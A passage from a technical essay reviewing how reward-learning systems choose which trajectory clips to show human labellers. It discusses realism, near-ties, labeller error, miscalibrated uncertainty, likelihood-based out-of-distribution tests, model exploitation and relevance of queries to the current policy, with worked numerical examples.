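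The driving game was harder. The clips were incomprehensible even at a high λ until Reddy and colleagues started each one from a real image and limited the optimiser to choosing the actions and the proportions in which the dynamics model mixes its five predicted outcomes. They also changed the likelihood term to compare the chosen proportions with the predicted ones. If the model gives 90% to staying on the road and 10% to skidding, the optimiser can still show a skid, with a penalty, but it cannot invent an image unrelated to any of the five predictions. However, the next state is an average of the five predictions, so an even mixture of two very different outcomes might look like neither.

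Reddy and colleagues also show what the clips look like without any penalty (λ = 0). Most resemble their realistic counterparts but are less lifelike and are optimized more aggressively for their acquisition function. The novelty clip is the exception, because the car stood still under the hard constraint but headed for the white void beyond the edge of the map at λ = 0. It is hard to say whether a person should label the void as new road, road already visited or off the road. No person labelled any of these clips, so "incomprehensible" is the researchers' own judgement, and nobody knows how many wrong labels such clips would have caused.

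Realism also doesn't help if the task is too complex for the person to judge. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Each step may look ordinary, yet the person still can't tell whether the whole sequence is good. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour.

### Questions that are almost ties

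Even simple, realistic clips can make a bad question if they are about equally good. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for plates, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If every answer were reliable, the best question would be whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because the answer would rule out about half the range. But hardly anyone could see the difference between those two speeds.

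The volume removal score actively favours such pairs. Suppose the robot knows that the person wants either the fastest or the slowest possible movement, with one unit of reward for each metre per second in the right direction, and it puts the chance of "fastest" at 70%. The scores for two possible questions are:

| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 2 or 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone who likes speed picks the faster clip | 55% | 99.8% |
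| Volume removed | 0.499 | 0.421 |
| Information gain | 0.006 bits | 0.86 bits |

Volume removal is highest when the average prediction is 50%. The average is about 70% for the easy question, because the robot already leans towards "fastest", while for the near-tie it stays between 45% and 55% whatever the robot believes about speed. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the total uncertainty about the answer. The person's uncertainty makes up almost all of that total for the near-tie and almost none of it for the easy question.

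The correction is only as good as the assumed noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore extend the Bradley–Terry formula with an "About Equal" answer and a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(τ₁ chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1 and two equally good clips, the person picks each clip 27% of the time and "About Equal" 46% of the time. If the first clip is better by 1, the person picks it 50% of the time, the worse clip 12% and "About Equal" 38%. Offering the option improved volume removal in simulation, since a pair of identical clips no longer gets the top score, but information gain still learned faster. Information gain's questions also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal's and slightly fewer than random questions. The simulated people made mistakes according to the same formula that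 the method used to predict them, so the test favoured the method.

After each question, the 15 participants in the driving and tossing tests also rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart. Another 12 people did the same for questions about a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish, significantly more than information gain did in driving and tossing. The study did not measure how often people answered wrongly, because they were giving their own preferences and there was no answer key.

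### How often people get it wrong

To measure how often people answer wrongly, researchers have to tell them what to prefer. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people a reference video of a four-legged robot walking with its body level at a height of 45 cm. For each pair of other walks, they chose the one closer to the reference or answered "can't decide". Everyone judged the same 105 pairs, taking about seven seconds for each.

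The difficulty of a pair depends on the difference between the two walks' total errors, with height and tilt each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A level walk at 53 cm and a walk at 45 cm with a tilt of 4 degrees look different, but both have an error of 0.14, so the pair is an exact tie. If the second walk is instead at 61 cm with a tilt of 8 degrees, its error is 0.57 and the difference is 0.42.

For the closest pairs, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. Above a difference of 0.4, they could always decide. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3. Suppose that on the closest pairs they decide 40% of the time and are right in 80% of those cases. Ignoring any information in the "can't decide" answers, such a question yields 0.4 × (1 − H(0.8)) = 0.11 bits, about a ninth of the 1 bit a clear pair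 could yield.

Such ties are common because successive versions of one policy behave alike. Kadokawa and colleagues train each new policy from scratch and compare it with earlier ones. They also train a second network on past "can't decide" answers and use its predictions to choose pairs and to reward new policies for being easy to tell apart from old ones. At the strictest threshold, a version without that extra reward needed more than three times as many questions. At the same threshold, the methods that drew both clips from a single policy had not learned the task after 2,000 questions. In those runs, a program declined every pair below the threshold and answered the rest correctly, so it was more consistent than the five people.

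Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, found the same pattern on three simulated tasks. When two clips differed less in return, people more often skipped the pair or chose the worse clip. The researchers then compared two ways of choosing questions about a walking robot, with people answering 100 questions in each of three runs. The baseline picked the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most.

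| | CLARIFY | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could decide | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained agent | 421 | 266 |

By the same calculation as before, a question chosen by disagreement yielded about 0.04 bits, while a question chosen by CLARIFY yielded about 0.28. A third of the answers were counted as errors, which is a high rate even though some may be differences of opinion, since the true reward is the benchmark's own formula and people had only a written description of good walking.

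Choosing pairs by disagreement probably leads to near-ties because small differences between the reward models are enough to reverse the predicted order of two almost equal clips. A scripted labeller that skipped near-ties could judge only 13% of the disagreement-chosen pairs on a hammering task, against 50% of the pairs from a plain baseline. Agents trained on the disagreement-chosen pairs still did better than the baseline's agents on all nine tasks, so how many pairs the labeller can judge can't be the only thing that matters.

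CLARIFY's design supports this. It learns a map of clips that places two clips far apart if people could decide between them and close together if people skipped the pair. It then favours pairs at distances where past answers were mostly clear, and picks among those by disagreement. When Mu and colleagues instead always chose the pairs likely to be clearest, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They suspect the questions had become too similar.

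Another way to account for difficulty is to choose the question that gives the most information relative to the effort of answering it. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Labels*, where people can rank several items or pick out an example instead of labelling one item at a time. On a task of judging whether words are positive or negative, their method cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone.

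Scripted labellers usually imitate human error in a narrower way. Many follow B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark with five types of flaw. Its artificial teachers choose at random with Bradley–Terry odds, weigh some moments of a clip more than others, reverse an answer by accident at a fixed rate, skip pairs in which neither clip is good enough, and call close pairs equal. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every query, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to judgements of single clips. All five flaws depend on reward, timing or chance, not on whether the clip makes sense, so a scripted teacher judges a car that passes through a wall as reliably as one that stays on the road. Experiments with such teachers can measure how much near-ties hurt learning, but they leave out the trouble Lang and Baum had.

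### Questions that never pay off

Selection rules can also keep choosing from a whole group of bad questions. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods were generally no better than random selection and sometimes worse. The answers came from existing datasets, so annotators getting tired or confused during the experiment did not cause these results.

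To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), and others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" for a shelf that holds several things.

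Karamcheti and colleagues call these questions collective outliers. The active learners requested labels for them first and moved on to easier questions only as the outliers ran low. The models remained uncertain about the outliers however many labels they received, so the next one looked valuable too. The same could happen when a robot learns from a person's answers. If the robot's hand hides the object at the end of certain clips, the person has to guess whether the grasp succeeded, the reward models keep disagreeing, and the system asks about another clip of the same sort.

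When Karamcheti and colleagues removed outliers by deleting the hardest half of the pool, the active learners needed as little as a half to a third of the labels that random selection did. Deleting a quarter helped less, and deleting a tenth helped even less. This confirms that the outliers were causing the problem, but an active learner can't remove them the same way, because identifying the hard questions required the answers to the whole pool. They suggest training a classifier to recognise unlearnable questions as the answers come in.

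A likelihood penalty would probably not catch these questions, because it lowers the score of isolated, unusual questions, and each collective outlier has thousands of neighbours. Whether a question is an outlier also depends on the learner. Current models can read a word on a car, but no model can tell which of several things on a shelf a question refers to.

### Telling people what to look at

A person may see both clips clearly and still compare them on fewer features than the robot assumes. Suppose a robot carries coffee past a person and a laptop. Clip A earns 3 more units of reward than clip B for the robot's distance from the person, and 2 fewer for its distance from the laptop. Someone who weighs both distances prefers A with probability 73%. Someone who considers only the distance from the person prefers A with probability 95%. If the robot assumes that people weigh both distances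 when they consider only the distance from the person, it will take their honest answers as evidence that the laptop matters less than it does.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build attention into the Bradley–Terry formula by giving every feature l of a clip its own factor β_l:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ β_l w_l (φ_l(B) − φ_l(A))))

Here φ_l is the amount of the feature in a clip, and w_l is its weight in the person's reward. If β_l is 0, the person ignores the feature.

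Their robot starts from demonstrations and works out which features the teacher handled consistently and which they neglected. A language model helps identify features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the consistent features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so information gain selects pairs that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. It then sets β to 0 for everything else.

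With simulated answers, the corrected starting beliefs improved the learned reward over standard information gain by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, and by 31% in the best case. The explanations were less reliable. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because people who look at one feature reveal nothing about how to balance it against the others.

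Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Each answered ten questions for each of two neglected features under every combination of methods. Merker and colleagues told them what the robot should achieve, so the results could be compared with a true reward. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the results significantly, and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced mental workload. The explanations still helped after ten questions, possibly because real participants did not ignore the other features as completely as simulated ones did.

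However, the participants did not significantly prefer having explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked deciding how to balance the features on their own. The robot in this study also knew for certain which feature the teacher had neglected. In practice, it would have to infer this, and a mistake would direct people's attention to the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues propose widening the instruction as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, but have not yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction partway through would confuse people.

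## When the uncertainty or likelihood estimate is wrong

The reward model can be poor even if the person labels every clip correctly, because learned estimates determine which clips the person sees. In ReQueST's objective, J(τ) + λ log p(τ), the reward models supply J and the generative model supplies p. Both estimates contain errors, and maximising the sum favours trajectories for which those errors raise it.

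Suppose that every candidate query has a true usefulness score of 0, but each estimated score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, entirely because of error. An optimiser that generates its own trajectories effectively compares a huge number of candidates, many of them far from the data, where the errors are likely to be largest.

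Scores that are too low also do harm. The person never sees those queries, so no answer can correct the mistake.

### Four networks that agree about the trap

Reddy and colleagues found that different random starting weights worked well enough in practice, and did not give each of ReQueST's four reward models its own sample of the labels. Such networks often disagree where labels are scarce, but nothing guarantees it. On the map, the first demonstrations contain no unsafe positions, so all four networks could treat the trap as more neutral ground. With invented numbers:

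| Position | Probability of "neutral" from each network | Information gain | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the trap | 96%, 97%, 97%, 98% | 0.001 bits | 0.03 | −10 |
| Edge of the goal | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.15 bits | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The networks assign the rest of the probability to "good". The edge of the goal scores over 100 times as high as the trap. J₊ leads to the inside of the goal, where the predicted reward is close to 1, and J₋ leads to places where the networks assign an even higher probability to "neutral". Only J_n, which ignores the predictions, might still lead to the trap.

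In the actual experiment, ReQueST did find the trap, helped by early queries spread fairly evenly over the map. A few dozen queries can cover a square like this, but not the space of possible driving images.

A better acquisition function would not solve the problem, because even the correct formula for the value of information weights each answer by its estimated probability, and here that estimate is wrong. In the earlier choice between the safe detour (a return of 3) and the shortcut (5 or −5), asking was worth 1.4 at a 70% chance of clear ground. If the networks wrongly agree on 99%, the agent takes the shortcut, and asking seems to be worth only 4.98 − 4.9 = 0.08. If the trap is there, the answer would have improved the return from −5 to 3, a gain of 8.

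Adding more networks of the same design gives a more precise estimate of what such networks usually predict, but it does not correct the mistake they share. Resampling the labels for each network, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not help here either, because the demonstrations contain no unsafe labels.

### Confidently right and confidently wrong

Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, measured how often reward models for language models are confident and wrong. Each model they tested gives an answer a predicted reward r and an uncertainty u. The answer's range is r ± βu, where β is a fixed scaling factor. When the model compares two answers, its prediction counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. If one answer scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and the other 1.0 ± 0.3, the model confidently predicts that people will prefer the first. If the first scores 2.0 ± 0.8 instead, the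 ranges overlap and the prediction is unconfident.

For active learning, a confident error is the worst outcome, because the pair appears not to need a label. Yang and colleagues therefore rank models by a score that rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

Score = C_right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − C_wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Here "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and C_right and C_wrong are how many of each were confident. A model that gets 80 pairs right (40 confidently) and 20 wrong (5 confidently) scores 0.48 − 0.14 = 0.34. If it becomes confident about three quarters of each group, its score falls to 0.30, although its accuracy has not changed.

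They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- 20 small networks that all read the features of one fixed language model
- eight versions of a language model, each with its own small set of trained adjustments
- one language model run repeatedly with random parts of its last stage switched off
- a weighted sum of a fixed language model's features, whose uncertainty grows as an answer's features depart from those in the training comparisons

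The weighted sum scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that use fixed features did much better when the language model had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. This is probably because the networks all depend on the same features. If the language model gives a harmful answer and a harmless one nearly the same features, none of the 20 networks can tell them apart, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

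The score improved less and less as models got larger, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Their calibration results are harder to reconcile with that explanation, because they also found that smaller models were slightly overconfident when most certain.

The predicted probabilities were usually within 10 percentage points of the actual frequencies on average. That is reassuring for ordinary answers, but an average can hide a small region where the estimates are badly wrong. Suppose a model is 99% sure about 2% of the pairs and right on only half of them. This adds at most one percentage point to the average error, but an agent that maximises predicted reward could end up in that region every time. Yang and colleagues tested on a fixed benchmark and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how reliable the estimates remain when an agent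 is optimised against them.

An ensemble can also overestimate uncertainty. Preferences depend only on differences in reward, so two networks can predict the same preferences even if one gives every answer 10 points more than the other. This meaningless gap inflates the uncertainty estimate. Yang and colleagues add a training term that keeps the rewards centred on zero, and say that researchers often overlook this step.

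### Likelier than the training data

The likelihood term has a different weakness. One would expect a generative model to give a low likelihood to images unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers from a set called SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image:

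| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| New photographs from CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 2.389 |
| Images of a single uniform colour | 0.589 |

The model assigned a much higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on, and a higher one still to blank images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap between the first two rows is about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 in the natural-log units of log p. Even with λ = 0.01, a penalty based on this model would give a house number a bonus of about 23 over an ordinary photograph. Ensemble disagreement with three categories can't exceed about 1.1, so the penalty would outweigh it and push the optimiser towards blank images.

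Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in three kinds of generative model and on several pairs of datasets. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect occurred in only one direction.

Their explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution. Suppose a model treats each of the 3,072 values as an independent standard normal variable. If an image's values vary half as much as the training data, its log-likelihood is higher by 0.375 nats per value on average, or 1,152 in total. Fading real photographs towards grey also raised their likelihood, as this account predicts. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative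 models* (2019) similarly concluded that likelihood strongly favours simple images, and proposed correcting for complexity.

ReQueST may assign too high a likelihood to a scene that is unfamiliar but simple. The white void beyond the edge of the driving map looks nothing like a road, but each blank screen is easy to predict from the one before it.

### Testing whether an input is typical

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, connected the result to typical sets. The typical set of a distribution contains the outcomes whose probability is close to the usual value, and nearly all samples fall inside it. As with the 100 coin tosses, the most probable outcome need not belong to it. With 3,072 standard normal variables, almost every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the centre,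 even though the density is highest there.

They therefore proposed a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. An input passes if:

|−log p(x) − average of −log p over the training data| ≤ ε

The threshold ε comes from held-out data, and in this case about 1% of familiar inputs failed the test. Averaging −log p over a batch of inputs can give a clearer signal. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two.

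That is a problem for composed queries, which have to be checked one at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test to single images, which it calls the most difficult scenario, and reports significant gains from a better diffusion model. But the test fails at any batch size if familiar and foreign inputs have the same likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on celebrity faces, and it gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as faces.

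An optimiser could also exploit the typicality test. Consider again a scene with 100 independent standard normal features, where J equals the first feature. The squared features of a typical scene add up to about 100. An optimiser that must keep the likelihood at its typical value can set the first feature to 10 and the others to zero. The squares then add up to exactly 100, so the scene passes, although a feature ten standard deviations from its average would never occur in practice. The ordinary penalty with λ = 1 would have stopped the first feature at 1. The test is useful for rejecting natural images from the wrong source but is a poor target for optimisation.

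### What newer generative models change

Researchers still disagree about the cause of these failures. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some blame the difference between density and typicality or errors in the estimated density, while others say that low-level details shared by many datasets dominate the likelihood. Better models alone may not solve the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites two earlier proofs that the effect can occur even with a perfect density estimate.

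*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example of why even a perfect model might not help. A model that captures how common each breed is may assign any dog a likelihood 100 times lower than any cat's, although both animals are familiar. The likelihood is accurate, but it doesn't measure whether the input belongs to a known kind.

Diffusion models have not fixed likelihood as a test for images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, compared detectors on 12 pairs of image datasets. Their measure is the probability that a detector rates a random foreign image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5:

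| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood from a diffusion model | 0.584 |
| The same, corrected for image complexity | 0.576 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 |
| Best earlier detector | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.897 |

DUO combines two signals. The first, how well a diffusion model restores an image after noise has been added, can be misleading. Suppose the training data form two separate groups, and a foreign image lies exactly halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which group an image came from, so the model restores every image to a point near the middle. It therefore restores the foreign image more accurately than the familiar ones. A blend of a 5 and a 7 could be mistaken for a familiar image in this way. The second signal, how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input, can still reveal the ambiguity.

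Even DUO scored only 0.544 when the familiar images were everyday objects from CIFAR-100 and the foreign ones were faces. Javid and colleagues tested it on existing datasets, not on images optimised to pass as familiar.

Likelihood does better on some other kinds of data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that it ranked unfamiliar protein families correctly on eight of nine datasets, although the values overlapped too much to separate them reliably from familiar ones. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood fails on images because it is computed in image space. When they applied a diffusion model to the features that a pre-trained network extracts from images, likelihood performed about as well as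 the best detectors.

This is probably the most promising approach for composed queries, but the features need to capture what makes a clip impossible. A network that recognises roads and cars may produce similar features whether or not a car overlaps a wall.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs if those inputs are spread uniformly over the space. An optimiser's queries don't meet this condition, because they concentrate where J is high and the penalty is too weak. Its search is more like that of Karczewski and colleagues, who looked directly for high likelihood and found cartoons and blurry pictures.

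### Clips of events that could not happen

Errors in the dynamics model can also cause the system to show the user impossible events. Suppose no car hits a wall in the driving data. The model has learned that cars moving forward keep moving forward, so it predicts that a car will pass through a wall. Every step matches the prediction, so log p is as high as for an ordinary drive.

If the goal is behind the wall, the route around the wall leaves time for three steps in the goal, and the route through it leaves time for five. Under J₊, the route through the wall scores 2 higher. When the model's predictions are equally uncertain along both routes, no value of λ changes this result. This is model exploitation, in which the optimiser picks a trajectory that scores well because the model is wrong.

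The person sees a car reach the goal and labels those steps "good". If the reward model grades only positions, these labels are correct and the main loss is a wasted question. Comparisons of whole clips can do more harm, because the person may prefer the shorter route, and the reward model may then assign reward to driving at the wall. In ReQueST, the agent also plans with the same dynamics model, so it might try the route for real. None of its queries would have shown the crash, so the person could not have labeled it "unsafe".

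The false successes in the *DreamTrue* study's generated videos are errors of this kind. An optimiser would make them more common by searching for them.

Several repairs are available, but each has a gap.

Pace and colleagues' Sim-OPRL uses an ensemble of dynamics models to penalise trajectories whose outcome is uncertain. If the recordings contain a few collisions, the models may well predict different results at the wall, and the penalty will discourage that route. But with no collisions in the recordings, the models may all predict that the car passes through the wall, just as the four reward models agreed about the trap.

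Optimising in a latent space, meaning over an autoencoder's short codes instead of pixels, keeps each image close to what the decoder can produce. Reddy and colleagues point out that this restrains the queries even when λ = 0. But it constrains each image separately, so every frame may show a convincing road while the car jumps from place to place between frames.

Hard feasibility, which ReQueST enforces by shooting, removes those jumps. But it relies entirely on the dynamics model, and the route through the wall is feasible under that model. Starting from a recorded image ensures only that the first frame is real. Each later frame is predicted from the previous one, so small errors can also add up. If every step places the car 1 cm too far to the left, it will be half a metre off after 50 steps.

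A typicality test would probably miss the route through the wall, since its log p is no different from that of an ordinary drive.

The most direct fix is to collect new recordings where the model is wrong. Reddy and colleagues suggest updating the generative model with data from the agent's behaviour in the training environment. The model could start to learn that walls are solid after one collision, but composed queries were meant to make that collision unnecessary.

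## When queries miss the behaviour that matters

A question can be wasted even if the person answers it correctly and the estimates used to choose it are sound. Suppose the dot on the map has learned to head for the goal but still overshoots it. A clip from early in training shows the dot circling its starting point. The reward models may score this clip differently, and a person may find it easy to judge. But the answer improves the reward model around the starting point, which the agent has learned to leave, while the area just past the goal stays unlabelled.

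Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. In their example, a robot is trying to pick up blocks. The system asks the overseer a supposedly informative question, but the robot learns from the answer only that it shouldn't harm people, not how to grasp a block. Many people would still want a robot to learn not to harm people before it leaves the laboratory. The question's usefulness therefore depends on whether the reward model is meant to help the agent during training or after deployment.

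### Clips from an earlier agent

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past trajectories in a replay buffer and keep learning from them after the agent's behaviour has changed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE, which Liu and colleagues compared with MoP-RL, draws its questions from the last 100 trajectories, many of which come from earlier versions of the policy.

Hu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a dot that has to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10) as fast as possible. A program answered each question by comparing two five-step clips by their distance from the goal, and each run had only eight questions. The researchers tried three ways of choosing clips: at random from the buffer, by ensemble disagreement, and from the agent's most recent behaviour. The first two usually picked clips from outside the region the current policy visited. Choosing from recent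 behaviour led to much faster learning. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward, but it penalised detours more strictly, which was what the agent needed.

They also give a bound that helps to explain the result. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the behaviour that the current policy produces, and α the average error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates long-run value. The estimated value of the policy's behaviour is then wrong, on average, by at most:

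ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. Reward errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the formula. However, the bound covers only the value of what the agent already does, and to improve, the agent also has to know whether other behaviour would be better.

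Their method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- It picks questions at random from the most recent trajectories (10 for most tasks, 30 or 60 for manipulation).
- It draws half of the agent's training samples from the same recent trajectories.
- It cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs, which gives the reward model more examples.

QPA has a single reward model and no estimate of uncertainty. PEBBLE used three reward models and chose questions by their disagreement. The final scores, averaged over five runs, were:

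| Task | Questions | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, running | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
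| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The gains on the two walker tasks are large. Those on the three manipulation tasks are only 5 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 43 points, so they are weak evidence of an improvement.

Because QPA makes three changes, the table can't show how much the choice of questions contributed. Hu and colleagues therefore added only QPA's method of choosing questions to PEBBLE on the walker and cheetah tasks. The chosen clips became much more probable under the current policy, and performance improved considerably. This is the best evidence that outdated questions were limiting PEBBLE's performance.

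In another test on the locomotion tasks, they drew 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. They conclude that exploring with questions wastes feedback, since old data contain high-reward behaviour only by chance. The test is good evidence against asking about the agent's past behaviour, but because the buffer holds only what the agent has already done, it is much weaker evidence against asking about behaviour the agent has yet to reach.

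Misalignment also can't explain every case in which choosing questions failed to help. Hu and colleagues point out that it does not arise in methods that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, such as Christiano and colleagues'. Outdated clips are therefore unlikely to explain why choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks.

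A program answered the questions in all nine benchmark tasks, always preferring the clip with the higher true return. Clips from similar policies are often too alike for people to compare. Kadokawa and colleagues tackled this problem, but the program's answers hide it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a version of it, suggesting that pairs from a very small buffer may be too similar to be informative.

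In a small test, two people from the research team also gave 100 preferences about the running cheetah, and could skip pairs that were hard to judge. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The cheetah trained on these preferences ran more naturally than the one trained on the program's answers, which sometimes rolled over. The program scored only forward speed, so it rated a cheetah lying down but still moving higher than one standing still.

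### Measuring relevance by likelihood

The age of a clip is a crude guide to its relevance. An old trajectory may resemble what the agent does now, and a recent one may be a failed experiment. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO: Diverse, Uncertain, On-Policy Query Generation and Selection*, measure relevance directly. (Their method has nothing to do with the image detector of the same name.) They give each stored trajectory the score:

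O(τ) = Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action in the recorded state. ReQueST's likelihood term instead contains the probability of each next state and ignores the probability of the actions. DUO can leave out the next-state probabilities because the recorded transitions really happened.

DUO favours trajectories in proportion to how far their score exceeds the average, and never picks one that scores below average. If the average is −200 and the standard deviation is 50, a trajectory scoring −150 gets a priority of 1, one scoring −100 gets 2, and one scoring −210 gets 0.

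Feng and colleagues give two further reasons not to choose questions by uncertainty alone. Some measures of uncertainty, such as entropy, also favour pairs that are inherently hard to judge. And if the system asks questions in batches, the most uncertain ones may all be about the same thing.

DUO therefore discards any pair for which all the reward models predict that the same clip will be preferred, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. If three models give the first clip a 30%, 60% and 80% chance of being preferred, the gap is 0.5. If they give 60%, 80% and 95%, DUO drops the pair, although the predictions differ. DUO then groups the remaining pairs by the predicted difference in reward at each step, and selects one pair from each group for the query.

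DUO was compared with five other methods, including PEBBLE and QPA, on three locomotion and four manipulation tasks, and performed best on five of the seven. It did slightly worse than QPA on the cheetah task. All the methods performed about equally on the door-opening task, but DUO needed only about 2,760 questions, while the others used nearly their whole budget.

Part of DUO's advantage could come from timing. Because it drops redundant questions, its budget lasts longer, and more of its answers arrive when the agent is already competent. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on the four-legged walking task, all of them improved, but DUO still did better. Their improvement is consistent with answers being most useful when they concern the agent's current behaviour.

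DUO also performed well with most kinds of scripted error, though QPA did slightly better when the errors were random. In a test with one person, who answered 150 questions for each method, the DUO agent stood and waved its right hind leg in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent could hardly stand.

The 2026 method in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* also selects questions by their likelihood under the current policy. The paper attributes the failure of many earlier strategies to outdated clips.

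### Just beyond what the agent does now

A system that asks only about current behaviour may never learn that better behaviour exists. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) makes this objection to QPA. An agent that follows the current reward model produces similar clips, and the answers improve the reward model only for behaviour like that in the clips. The agent can then settle on mediocre behaviour without anyone having judged the alternatives.

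PB² trains several agents at once and asks people to compare clips from different agents. One agent simply maximises the predicted reward. At each step, the others maximise:

predicted reward + λ log q(i | s)

Here q(i | s) is the probability that a separate classifier, given only state s, assigns to the correct agent i. With four agents, a state that each is equally likely to have visited contributes log ¼ = −1.39, and one that the classifier attributes to the right agent with 90% confidence contributes −0.11. The agents therefore earn more by visiting different states. An agent loses this bonus if its predicted return falls below a set fraction of the first agent's, so that it isn't rewarded for behaviour that is different but useless.

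In theory, an ensemble could provide the variety if each agent followed a different reward model. Driss and colleagues tried this, but the reward models became so similar that the agents behaved much like QPA's. They report that PB² explores more effectively when the reward has a complex structure. It also handles a labeller's inconsistent answers about similar clips much better, probably because clips from different agents are easier to tell apart.

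The region just outside the current policy's range matters because the next update will take the agent there. Suppose a walking robot has learned to lean forward slightly, and all the labelled clips show it upright or leaning a little. If the reward model wrongly predicts that leaning further is better, the next policy will lean further and may fall. Asking about clips of the current posture won't reveal the mistake.

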